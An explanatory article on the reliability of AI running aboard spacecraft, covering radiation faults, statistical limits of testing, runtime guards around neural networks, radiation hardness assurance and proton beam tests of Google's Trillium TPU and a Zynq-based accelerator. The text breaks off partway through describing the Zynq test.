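# Layered reliability for AI on spacecraft: hardware, algorithms, safety envelopes and mission verification

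## What can go wrong when a spacecraft runs AI?

Onboard artificial intelligence is software, usually a neural network, that runs on a spacecraft's computer instead of on the ground. Satellites use it to sort images before transmission, detect faults in their equipment and avoid collisions. In orbit, radiation disrupts the computer, the camera records scenes unlike any in the training data, and nobody can replace a broken part. Engineers therefore assess the system's reliability, which is the probability that it does what is required under stated conditions for a stated time.

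### Neural networks and why they fly

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is data such as the brightness values of an image. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer's output is the answer, such as whether each pixel shows cloud or clear sky, or the distance to another satellite. During training, a computer compares the network's answers with known correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The weights usually stay fixed after that. Running the trained network on new data is called inference. Accuracy is the share of correct answers it gives on test data, which are examples the developers kept out of training.

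Running AI would be easier on the ground, where computers are faster and people can repair them. The main obstacle is the radio link. A satellite in low orbit can reach a ground station only during short contact windows, and bandwidth is limited even then. The European Space Agency's Φ-Sat-1, launched in 2020, therefore carried a neural network that identified cloudy images so the satellite didn't have to send them. Delay matters more farther from Earth. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there cannot wait for advice about an obstacle in front of it. Sometimes a spacecraft has no contact with Earth at all and has to operate on its own.

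The workloads have grown since Φ-Sat-1. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a satellite in orbit running a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary text.

### What radiation does to electronics

Campola (2024), in *Radiation Effects & EEE Parts Selection*, a talk for builders of small satellites, traces the particles to three sources: belts of protons and electrons trapped by a planet's magnetic field, particles from the Sun, and galactic cosmic rays from the remnants of exploded stars outside the solar system. All three vary over time. Solar activity rises and falls over about eleven years, and one eruption can raise the particle count enormously for a day.

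Some radiation damage accumulates gradually. Passing particles trap charge in a chip's insulating layers, which shifts the voltage at which the transistors switch until the chip leaks current or stops working. Engineers call the accumulated exposure total ionizing dose (TID) and measure it in rad or thousands of rad (krad). One rad is 0.01 joules of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. Dose builds up fairly predictably, so a designer can estimate the total for a mission and choose a part rated for more than that.

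The rest is chance. One energetic particle that crosses the wrong spot can deposit enough charge to disturb a circuit immediately. The general term is single-event effect (SEE), and the effects differ a good deal in how much they matter:

- A single-event upset (SEU) flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It does no lasting damage to the chip, but the wrong value stays in memory until something overwrites it.
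- A single-event functional interrupt (SEFI) stops a device working until a reset or a restart.
- A latch-up switches on an unintended current path inside the chip, in effect a short circuit. Unless something cuts the power quickly, the heat can destroy the chip.

A frozen computer is easy to notice, and a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its regular signal stops, can often deal with it. A flipped bit may instead change a result while the program runs normally to its end. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC) because there is no sign that the result is wrong. It is especially easy to miss in a neural network, because a corrupted output, such as a cloud map, can still arrive on time and in the right format.

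Radiation exposure depends heavily on the orbit, so a part's clean record in one orbit is weak evidence that it will work in another. Campola gives the example of a part that succeeds for a year in low Earth orbit, where it absorbs 2 krad while a memory records 500 single-event effects. A year in a polar orbit would bring 6 krad and roughly ten times as many events, partly because particles reach lower altitudes near the poles. Heavier particles are much more common beyond the Earth's magnetic field. Nine days in lunar orbit bring about 9 heavier particles per square centimetre that deposit energy densely, about as many as a full year on the International Space Station. A one-day solar storm brings 86 per square centimetre.

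Shielding reduces radiation dose a great deal but helps much less with single-event effects. On one curve from Campola, thickening the aluminium around a part from 0.05 to 2.5 millimetres cuts the dose from 7,300 krad to 15 krad. Adding more metal brings smaller and smaller gains, and some of the most disruptive particles get through any practical thickness.

A mission can also buy radiation-hardened chips, which the manufacturer has designed and qualified to withstand a specified level of radiation. The alternative is commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts, which are not designed for space. In its survey of small-spacecraft avionics, NASA describes COTS parts as faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient, but often highly susceptible to radiation. Small satellites usually compromise by surrounding a commercial processor and memory with hardened watchdog timers, error-correcting circuits and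 spare units. Neural networks need so much computation that they push designers towards commercial parts.

According to a NASA technical bulletin, even a hardened part may not tolerate every type of radiation effect, so a good dose rating does not rule out bit flips. Campola writes that as transistors shrink, the most common type of chip generally becomes more resistant to radiation dose but more susceptible to single-event effects such as bit flips. A modern AI processor could therefore last the whole mission and still make calculation errors.

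### From a particle strike to a failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure is a departure from required behaviour. If a particle strike flips a bit in memory and changes one of the cloud filter's weights, the strike is the fault and the wrong weight is the error. If the filter then throws away a clear picture, that is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program may overwrite the bad value before reading it, or the value may be too unimportant to change the answer.

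Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification. This matters for neural networks because people tend to use them for tasks that are hard to specify fully, such as recognizing clouds.

Onboard AI can fail because the computer miscalculates, because the model misjudges an input that the computer processed correctly, or because parts that each work correctly interact badly.

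Miscalculation is the failure that radiation causes most directly. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) reports that a data recorder on NASA's OrbView-2 mission had more than 200 bit flips a day. A flip's effect on a neural network depends on where it occurs. A computer stores a weight much like a number in scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Lange and colleagues show that flipping one bit of the exponent turns a weight of 12.38 into about 53 billion. A flip in the last digits would barely change the number.

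They then flipped single bits in three networks trained to detect clouds, and found that most flips had a negligible effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell most when the flips hit exponents in the first and last layers. The experiment altered stored weights in software, one bit at a time, so it does not show what happens when a processor hangs or burns out. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any stray particle will wreck a network. Researchers had also given the subject surprisingly little attention. Of the 63 papers on machine learning aboard satellites that Lange and colleagues reviewed, 29 never mention radiation.

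A model can give a wrong answer even when the hardware computes every bit correctly. The same cloud-detection networks use a design that AIKO, a European company that builds AI for spacecraft, deploys in orbit. Before anyone injected a fault, the networks' average accuracy on test images was 88.9 percent, and about 15 percent of what they marked as cloud was not cloud. A hardened processor would not improve these figures, because hardware faults did not cause the errors.

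Radiation can also lead to misjudgement by damaging camera sensors. The damage leaves some pixels permanently too bright, so the network receives images unlike those it was trained on. The computer processes these images correctly, so checking its arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

The vision-language model that Li and colleagues ran in orbit is an example of a bad interaction, although they do not classify it that way. A satellite can shed heat only by radiating it away, which limits how long it can sustain heavy computation. In orbit, heat interrupted a long AI job partway, leaving the team with the problem of recovering the intermediate results it held in memory. Such a job can stop even when the model computes correctly and the thermal protection works as intended. A bad interaction can also be a simple data mismatch, such as one module sending a 32-bit number to another that expects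 16 bits. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written jointly by European space agencies and industry as guidance for such systems, lists this mismatch as a failure mode.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

How reliable an AI system on a spacecraft needs to be depends on the consequences of its failures. Suppose a cloud filter and a docking controller each go wrong once in a hundred uses. The filter occasionally discards a good image, but it is still reliable enough for its job, because the satellite will probably pass over the same place again and the filter saves the bandwidth that cloudy images would have used. The docking controller, which steers one spacecraft into contact with another, causes a collision in one in a hundred approaches, which makes it too unreliable to fly.

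ECSS grades severity on four levels: minor mission degradation, major mission degradation, loss of the mission, and catastrophe, which includes loss of life and loss of a crewed craft that the system connects to. Software then receives a criticality category from A, the strictest, to D. A cloud filter would normally be in category D. A docking controller that could destroy a crewed station would be in A if nothing else could prevent its mistake from causing the disaster. A suitable safeguard, such as independent hardware or an operating procedure, could move it down to B. If the safeguard is itself software, that software has to meet category A.

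The machine learning handbook does not cover category A. In practice, its guidance therefore applies to a neural network in that position only if something else can catch the network's mistakes. Safety requirements help explain this gap. For aircraft, ECSS quotes a requirement that the probability of a catastrophic event be below one in a billion per flight hour, and no network with an accuracy of 89 percent, or even 99.9 percent, comes near that by itself.

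The severity of an error depends on how the network is used, not on the network itself. When emergency crews are waiting for images of a flood, a cloud filter may discard the one they need. Similarly, Campola argues that an electronic part may need no extra protection if its errors are only a nuisance, but needs mitigation or a different design if an error could end the mission.

### Four layers of protection

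Engineers have a range of defences against these failures, and they fall into four layers:

1. Screened hardware: engineers test chips, or samples from a production lot, and reject those that radiation would destroy or disturb too often, which reduces miscalculation at its source.
2. Robust algorithms: designers build the network and its surrounding software to withstand the miscalculations that still occur, and to cope with unfamiliar inputs that the model might misjudge.
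3. A safety envelope around the AI's commands: a monitor checks each command against the limits within which the spacecraft is safe, and changes or replaces a dangerous one, whether a miscalculation or a misjudgement produced it.
4. Verification of the mission as a whole: teams analyse and test the complete system, including its power, heat, communications and ground operators, to find the bad interactions that tests of separate parts would miss.

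## Why does high test accuracy not show that a spacecraft is reliable?

A network that is right on 99.9 percent of its test images may still be unreliable on a spacecraft, so high accuracy alone does not justify leaving out any of the four layers to save money, electrical power or engineering time. Accuracy is an average over a collection of images, so it ignores their order and counts a harmless error and a disastrous one equally. Reliability concerns a whole mission, or one phase of it, and depends on the order in which errors occur and what each of them does to the spacecraft.

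### One accuracy figure, two failure rates

Suppose a satellite approaches another using a camera and a neural network that locates the target in each frame. The network is right on 99.9 percent of frames, and an approach lasts 600 frames. The controller can tolerate two errors in a row, but three in a row make the approach fail.

Suppose the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one frame does not make an error in the next any more likely. The chance that three particular consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. An approach of 600 frames has 598 places where a run of three could start, so about 6 approaches in 10 million fail.

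Now suppose the network errs only when sunlight glares off the target, which happens once every 30,000 frames on average and causes 30 wrong frames in a row. Its accuracy is still 99.9 percent. But 30,000 frames make up only 50 approaches, and an episode of glare almost always causes the approach it occurs in to fail. About 2 percent of approaches fail, roughly 35,000 times as many as before. A test on separate, shuffled images would give both networks the same score.

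Clustered errors are not always worse. It depends on what the spacecraft can tolerate:

| What makes an approach fail | Failures with independent errors | Failures with 30-frame glare episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong frame | 45% | 2% |
| Three wrong frames in a row | 0.00006% | 2% |
| 31 wrong frames in a row | practically none | none |

If a single wrong frame is fatal, independent errors do far more damage than errors clustered in a few approaches, because they affect more approaches. The glare does no harm if the satellite can coast through 30 bad frames on its last good measurement.

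Control software tends to fail in bursts. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) give several reasons in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency's suppliers. A program may carry a corrupted value from one cycle to the next. An overloaded computer is probably still overloaded a moment later. Inputs also change gradually. Consecutive camera frames, for example, show nearly the same scene, so software that mishandles one will probably mishandle the next. Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing whole mission phases where possible, and stating the requirement as a probability of surviving the phase instead of a failure rate per frame.

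A fatal road accident shows how much the sequence of classifications can matter. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking with a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to other, back to vehicle, then to bicycle and to unknown. As a result, the tracking software never determined where she was heading.

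### Which errors does the average hide?

High average accuracy can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common situations at the expense of rare ones, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). If the rare situations become common in operation, the error rate rises. For example, a docking network trained on few images with glare could score very well in testing and still fail in an orbit where the Sun is behind the target. Partly for this reason, the National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. They recommend that developers measure performance separately in each operating scenario and require lower error rates where errors do more harm.

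The type of error also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. A needless intervention makes the car brake, while a missed danger can cause a crash. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two errors of each kind, so it is right 99.992 percent of the time. A less detailed log would record four failures but not their types. Salako and Muhammad show mathematically that an assessor who makes cautious assumptions about the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The same would apply to a docking monitor whose log did not distinguish needless aborts from missed collision risks.

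### How much does a clean test record prove?

The obvious remedy is to test whole approaches and count the failures. That measures the right thing, but it takes a great many tests.

If approaches are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n approaches without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n approaches without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. At that confidence, it takes about 150 approaches without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 2 percent, like the one that glare caused above, and about 3 million to rule out a rate of one in a million.

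*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95 percent confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, a record this clean would turn up at most 5 percent of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without some belief about the system from before the test.

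Cars illustrate how much testing it can take to demonstrate reliability. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse, a figure cited in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

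Mission planners usually want to predict whether a system will keep working, and a clean test record is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby, drawing on Littlewood and Strigini's classic paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), write that if a system runs for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it runs for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. This is because a clean record fits many failure rates. The system may be excellent, or it may be mediocre and lucky. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving s more is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. To reach 95 percent, t must be 19 times s, so a one-year mission would need 19 years of testing without a failure.

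Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, to show that a system meets the aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. A spacecraft function may not need such a low failure rate, but by the same reasoning, demonstrating even a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours would take more than 11 years, which is longer than many missions.

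All these calculations assume that the tests resemble the mission. The tests have to be a random sample from the operational profile, which is the set of probabilities that different inputs, and different sequences of inputs, occur in real use. For the docking camera, the tests need the right mixture of sun angles, distances, target rotations and sensor ages, in realistic order. There also has to be a correct way to determine whether each test succeeded. Finally, the future has to be like the past, so engineers have to check, for example, that errors do not slowly build up in memory.

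A new spacecraft has no flight record from which to estimate its operational profile, so engineers rely on simulators. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the simulator and the control software can both contain the same misunderstanding of the physics, in which case no amount of simulated testing would reveal the fault. They also point out that a small inaccuracy in the profile may hardly affect a claim of one failure in a thousand but seriously undermine a claim of one in a million.

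Testing is still good at finding badly unreliable systems, though it is very poor at proving that a system is extremely reliable. A fault in the first Space Shuttle's software gave it a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the fault delayed the first launch. About 200 realistic starts would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, so even one sufficiently realistic test could have caught the problem.

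### Prior confidence and staged use

The 50–50 result applies when nobody knows anything about the system beyond its test record. Engineers usually know more, because they have examined the design, checked the code and followed a careful process. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a method for combining that knowledge with the test record.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior probability, which is a belief from before the test, and updates it with the results. Ordinarily, the engineer has to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which is hard to justify in such detail. In the simplest version of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) that Bishop and colleagues describe, the engineer supplies only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. The calculation then assumes the worst case for everything else.

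Suppose there is a 90 percent probability that no fault exists. If there is a fault, a severe one would probably have shown up already, and a very mild one may never show up. The worst case is a fault between these extremes. When the forecast is five times as long as the past operation, the worst-case fault has about a 69 percent chance of staying hidden until now and an 11 percent chance of staying hidden to the end of the forecast. The probability of no failure during the forecast is then (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.11) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69), or 94 percent. With no prior knowledge, the formula t/(t + s), where t is the length of past operation and s is the length of the forecast, gives only 17 percent.

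Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence an engineer needs in order to be 95 percent confident of no mishap:

| Length of the forecast, as a multiple of past operation without a mishap | Prior confidence needed that there is no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

For a long forecast, nearly all the confidence must be established before the operation begins, because the method adds no evidence of its own. Doubt about the prior can greatly raise the estimated risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gives the example of a claim that a system fails once in 10 million missions. If there is a 10 percent chance that the claim is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, almost all of it due to that doubt.

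Prior confidence is harder to gain in neural networks than in ordinary software, because engineers can understand how ordinary software works but cannot read a network's millions of weights in the same way. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence that a self-driving car for public roads is free of dangerous faults. They find such confidence more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting, such as a factory or a mine.

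CBI also allows a system to enter service in stages. Developers show that it is safe enough for a short period with few copies in service, then use the record from that period to justify the next, rather than proving at the outset that it will be safe for its whole life. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. In their example, a system eventually needs assurance for a billion hours, but its first year of service totals only 100,000 hours. With strong prior confidence, each hour of failure-free testing supports a prediction for about ten hours of service, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets airliner certification in a similar way, since flight tests before certification could never cover the tens of millions of flights that a successful type eventually makes.

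This confidence runs out sooner when a fleet is growing. With the fivefold multiplier, one clean year supports confidence in five more years if the number of vehicles stays fixed. If new vehicles enter service at a steady rate, Bishop and colleagues calculate that it supports confidence in only about 1.45 more years. A company that keeps adding satellites to a constellation would face the same problem.

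The earlier record also supports confidence only if the system and its use have not changed for the worse. A software update may put that record in doubt, and so could radiation damage to a camera, even if the software is unchanged. In Bishop and colleagues' version, a single mishap removes that confidence completely.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that relying mainly on a lack of accidents so far exposes the public to undue risk while the evidence accumulates. Koopman extends this criticism to phased deployment and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and would instead bootstrap on the safety case, the reasoned argument for why the system is safe.

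Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it rests on justified prior confidence, which is the only form they defend. They concede that early users bear a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start and the operating record then lowers the estimate. The two sides still disagree about how often anyone can justify the prior confidence. For machine learning, Koopman's caution seems well placed. It also matters who bears the early risk, because near a crewed station that would include the crew.

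### Guard the AI, or assure the AI?

If testing cannot establish very high reliability and nobody can inspect a network as they would ordinary code, there are two broad approaches, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective and the trustworthiness perspective.

In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible. They surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. The claim that the system is safe then depends on the guards, which engineers can understand and verify by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers long ago took much the same approach to commercial off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the aircraft's position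 and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, however badly the AI behaves.

A guard works less well when it has to interpret a complicated scene. In a self-driving car, the guard may need a neural network to find pedestrians. If it relies on the main system's detections instead, it will miss any pedestrian that the main system misses. A guard with its own simple sensors avoids this, but its interventions are crude. It may brake sharply when a small lane change would have been enough, or react to dangers that do not exist. For some tasks, there is nothing to check the output against. No simple device on a satellite can check whether a cloud map is correct, because a device that could would make the network almost unnecessary.

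Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance of the model itself through careful training, testing, internal safeguards and analysis. The National Academies lean toward this view when they call for redesigned components with verified accuracy throughout their operational design domain, the conditions in which the function is specified to work. This approach is attractive because a better model helps with every task, including those that no guard can check.

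Much of the evidence is statistical, so the limits on testing described above apply to it. Mathematical proofs can show that small changes to an image will not change a network's answer, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these proofs have worked only for relatively simple systems. The proofs also do not show that the answer is correct, because a network can consistently give the same wrong answer. The National Academies add that a component that detects unfamiliar inputs is valid only if its training data varied in all the important ways, which developers cannot check before deployment.

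Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end of a spectrum between the two approaches. A system's position on it depends on how much its assurance case, the structured argument for its safety, relies on the AI. They want mixtures of the two because a guard may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings. Engineers can then guard that guard with something simpler, and so on until they reach a component that they can verify conventionally. The intermediate guard does not have to be perfect. If it handles most problems smoothly, the crude final guard rarely has to act.

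Whether to rely on evidence about the model alone or add a guard also depends on how rare failures have to be. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with failure rates of about one in a thousand and strong assurance with about one in a billion. Evidence about the model alone could be enough for a cloud filter. The case for a guard is much stronger for a docking controller, particularly if the satellite can measure its distance and closing speed with conventional instruments. If the guard relied on the same camera as the network, glare could cause both to fail.

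## What does screening and testing the hardware establish?

A guard can protect a spacecraft only if the guard's own computer works, so engineers begin with the first layer, screened hardware. In a process called radiation hardness assurance, they predict the radiation, set a margin, test parts, reject unsuitable ones and add protections against the disturbances that remain. Beam tests of AI chips suggest that this process is much better at showing that a chip will survive than that its answers will be right.

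### Predicting the radiation and setting a margin

To predict each part's radiation exposure, engineers start with the orbit, launch date and mission length. They use models of the radiation belts, the Sun and cosmic rays to calculate which particles will reach the spacecraft, then work out how much radiation gets through the surrounding structure to each part. One method in ECSS's *Radiation hardness assurance* (2025), the European standard for this work, traces the shielding in at least 2,000 directions around the part. Engineers must also count the dose that a circuit board receives from X-ray inspection on the ground.

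Nobody can forecast space weather years ahead, so a mission's predicted radiation exposure may be wrong. *Avionics Radiation Hardness Assurance (RHA) Guidelines* (Hodson, Pellish and colleagues, 2021), a guide for NASA projects, describes uncertainty in the models as unavoidable. The guide's standard models of the radiation belts date from 1976 and 1991. It also warns that a satellite with electric propulsion may spend a long time in the belts while spiraling slowly out to its final orbit.

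The next step is to compare the predicted dose with the dose the part can withstand. The radiation design margin is the dose at which a part stops meeting its requirements, divided by the dose it is predicted to receive over its design life. ECSS requires a margin of at least 1.2, so a part predicted to receive 10 krad must withstand at least 12 krad. This margin allows for differences between parts and errors in the tests, while uncertainty about the environment should be included in the predicted dose.

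Engineers find the dose that a part can withstand by irradiating a few samples and measuring how much their electrical properties change. They then calculate a cautious limit:

limit = average change + K × standard deviation

K is larger when there are fewer samples. For 90 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of parts stay within the limit, it is 4.26 with three samples and 2.07 with ten. Suppose a certain dose raises a chip's leakage current by 10 milliamps on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the circuit can tolerate a rise of 16. With three samples, the limit is 10 + 4.26 × 2, or 18.5 milliamps, so the part fails, but with ten samples and the same spread it is 14.1, so the part passes. The formula assumes the changes follow a bell curve, and it can mislead if a few chips are much weaker than the rest.

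The samples also have to represent the chips that will fly. Manufacturers make chips in batches called lots, and radiation tolerance can vary between lots. If the samples came from a different lot, ECSS requires a new test of the flight lot when the dose margin is below 2 or the part is optoelectronic, such as a camera sensor. NASA advises buying commercial parts from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor, with a code that identifies the lot. Without the code, a team cannot tell whether an earlier test applies to its chips.

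### What can the radiation tests miss?

Dose tests usually use gamma rays, which deliver years of radiation in hours or days. Such fast tests can overstate how well some chips will survive, because certain bipolar transistors, common in analogue circuits, degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly, as it does in space. ECSS therefore limits tests of parts that contain them to 360 rad per hour. Even that rate is about 1,600 times faster than the 2 krad a year in Campola's low-orbit example. Gamma rays are also a poor test for displacement damage, in which particles knock atoms out of place and spoil camera pixels, so engineers test for that separately.

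Testing for single-event effects requires a particle accelerator. Engineers run the chip in a beam, count the events and divide by the number of particles per square centimetre, which gives the cross-section. They repeat this with different heavy ions because the result depends on linear energy transfer (LET), the energy a particle deposits per unit of distance, divided by the density of the material. LET is measured in MeV·cm²/mg, where an MeV is a million electronvolts. Below some threshold LET, particles do not deposit enough energy to cause the effect. ECSS treats a silicon part as immune if the threshold is above 60. Otherwise engineers have to analyse the effects of heavy ions on the mission, and also those of protons if the threshold is below 15.

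The rule of three also applies when a radiation test finds no failures. A typical test for latch-up, a short circuit that can burn out a chip, exposes the chip to 10 million ions per square centimetre. If none of them causes a latch-up, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chip's latch-up cross-section is below 3 ten-millionths of a square centimetre. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how many such ions the mission will meet.

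Many teams test with protons instead. Hospitals that treat cancer with protons offer beam time, and the particles pass easily through a chip's packaging. With ordinary heavy-ion beams, engineers often have to open the package and may have to thin the chip. But protons usually disturb a circuit indirectly, by hitting an atomic nucleus and producing a heavier fragment. According to Hodson and colleagues, fragments from 200 MeV protons in silicon reach an LET of at most about 15, and nearly all the strongest ones travel less than 8 thousandths of a millimetre. A chip that latches up only when hit by a cosmic ray with an LET of 40 could therefore pass a proton test. Hodson and colleagues consider proton tests alone insufficient for critical hardware beyond low Earth orbit.

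Some teams save more money by irradiating a whole circuit board. This can show whether hardware and software work together under radiation, but Guertin, in a paper for a small-satellite conference, writes that it leaves significant risk. Identifying which component caused a failure is also hard, and the board may not be built until it is too late to change the design.

If a part fails, the team can replace it, pick a better lot, add shielding or redesign the circuit to tolerate the change. Radiation-hardened processors are the obvious replacement, but they are slow. The main computer on NASA's Perseverance rover has a single-core hardened processor that runs at up to 200 MHz. The Ingenuity helicopter, which the rover carried to Mars, used a commercial phone chip with four cores running at more than 2,000 MHz. Clock speed is only a crude measure of computing power.

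### Protections against the remaining errors

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each word of data. A common code can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect, but not repair, two. Engineers combine it with scrubbing, which means regularly reading through the memory and writing back corrected values before a second flip can hit the same word. These methods protect data only while it is in memory. If the processor multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory will store the wrong product with valid check bits.

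Watchdog timers restart frozen computers but cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time.

Current limiting protects against latch-up by cutting the power when a chip suddenly draws too much current. The chip may survive but be weaker afterwards, so ECSS requires engineers to measure the latch-up current and test the protection circuit with that current. Cutting the power also erases the data the chip was processing.

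With triple modular redundancy, three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1 in 100,000, that is about 3 in 10 billion. This takes roughly three times the hardware and power, which is hard to provide for a large AI chip. Voting protects only against errors in calculation, because three copies of the same network will give the same wrong answer when they misclassify an unfamiliar image.

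Voting also loses much of its advantage in a solar storm, when the error rate of every part rises at once. If a storm makes each copy 100 times as likely to be wrong, the vote is about 10,000 times as likely to fail. Hodson and colleagues therefore want engineers to verify such protections in the worst environment the mission may meet, not the average one.

### Google's Trillium chip

Google makes tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that train and run neural networks in data centres, and hopes to put them on satellites through its Suncatcher project. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the first published radiation test of such a chip. The researchers put a Trillium TPU and its host server in a beam of 67 MeV protons and ran memory tests, arithmetic-unit tests, and a transformer, the type of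 network behind most language models. They expect a dose of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission, in the planned low orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium.

Radiation dose caused no permanent failure in the chips tested. The most sensitive part was the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in the same package. It began to show irregularities at 2 krad, almost three times the expected dose. The other tests kept running up to 15 krad, the highest dose tested, but only one chip received that much. An ECSS margin requires a conservative limit calculated from several samples, so the ratio of almost three does not qualify as one.

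Single-event effects were much more frequent. Dividing the mission's 750 rad by the dose per event in the beam gives the number to expect in five years:

| Event | Dose per event in the beam | Expected events in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad | 38 to 52 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 17 |
| Crash of the TPU system | 5,000 rad | 0.15 |
| Crash from the host's processor | 450 rad | 1.7 |
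| Crash from the host's memory | 400 rad | 1.9 |

The figure of 0.15 means about a 14 percent chance of at least one crash. The ordinary server components beside the TPU would crash far more often than the TPU, so screening only the TPU would miss the main cause of crashes. Uncorrectable errors in the TPU's memory, which halted tests in the beam, could interrupt the work even more often.

The silent corruptions came mainly from the chip's logic and its small internal memory. In some cases the output was wrong even though the high-bandwidth memory had reported no uncorrectable error. Better error correction in that memory would not have prevented these errors.

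The conversion assumes that every rad in orbit disturbs the chip as much as a rad from the beam, so it probably leaves out some events. Cosmic rays add so little to the total dose that engineers can ignore them when calculating it, but a single heavy ion can still flip bits or cause a latch-up. The figure of 17 memory errors, however, may be too high. A beam can deliver a second hit before the memory has corrected the first, which Hodson and colleagues say makes error correction look much worse than it would be in space. The beam also passed through a heatsink and a circuit board, so the protons reached the chip with less energy and a wider range of energies, which may not match those in orbit.

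Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the same assumption but present the result differently. With one silent corruption per 17 rad and one inference per second, they estimate a failure in about one of every 3 million inferences, which they consider probably acceptable. This agrees with the table, since 44 corruptions in five years, or about 158 million seconds, is one per 3.6 million inferences. But the failure rate per inference depends on how fast the chip runs. At 100 inferences per second it would be 100 times lower, although the number of corruptions per year would be the same.

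Silent corruptions also become more frequent as the fleet grows. If each satellite in the design's illustrative cluster of 81 carried just one TPU, the cluster would have about two silent corruptions a day. These errors matter more for training, where one wrong number can affect the weights that all later steps build on. The team says this needs further study.

### The Zynq test: 39 wrong answers and no alarm

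The Trillium tests that ran the transformer stopped at the first significant error, so they measured how often errors began but not how long they lasted. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) let the network keep running after errors and logged its outputs.

Their device was a small commercial board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. The chip's ordinary processor ran Linux, and its programmable logic, circuitry that engineers can configure after manufacture, ran an open-source AI accelerator called Tensil. A separate memory chip without error correction held the model and the data. The network sorted small pictures into ten classes. The team used only ten pictures, all of which the network had classified correctly before the test, so they always knew the right answer.

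The team irradiated the board with protons of 20, 40 and 58 MeV at a cyclotron in Kraków while it ran inferences in blocks of 100, each lasting about 2.3 seconds. The software tested a small part of the memory before each block and reloaded the accelerator and the model after it. The team also monitored the running program, the operating system kernel's error log, the network connection and the power supply. They started 92 blocks, of which 83 finished.

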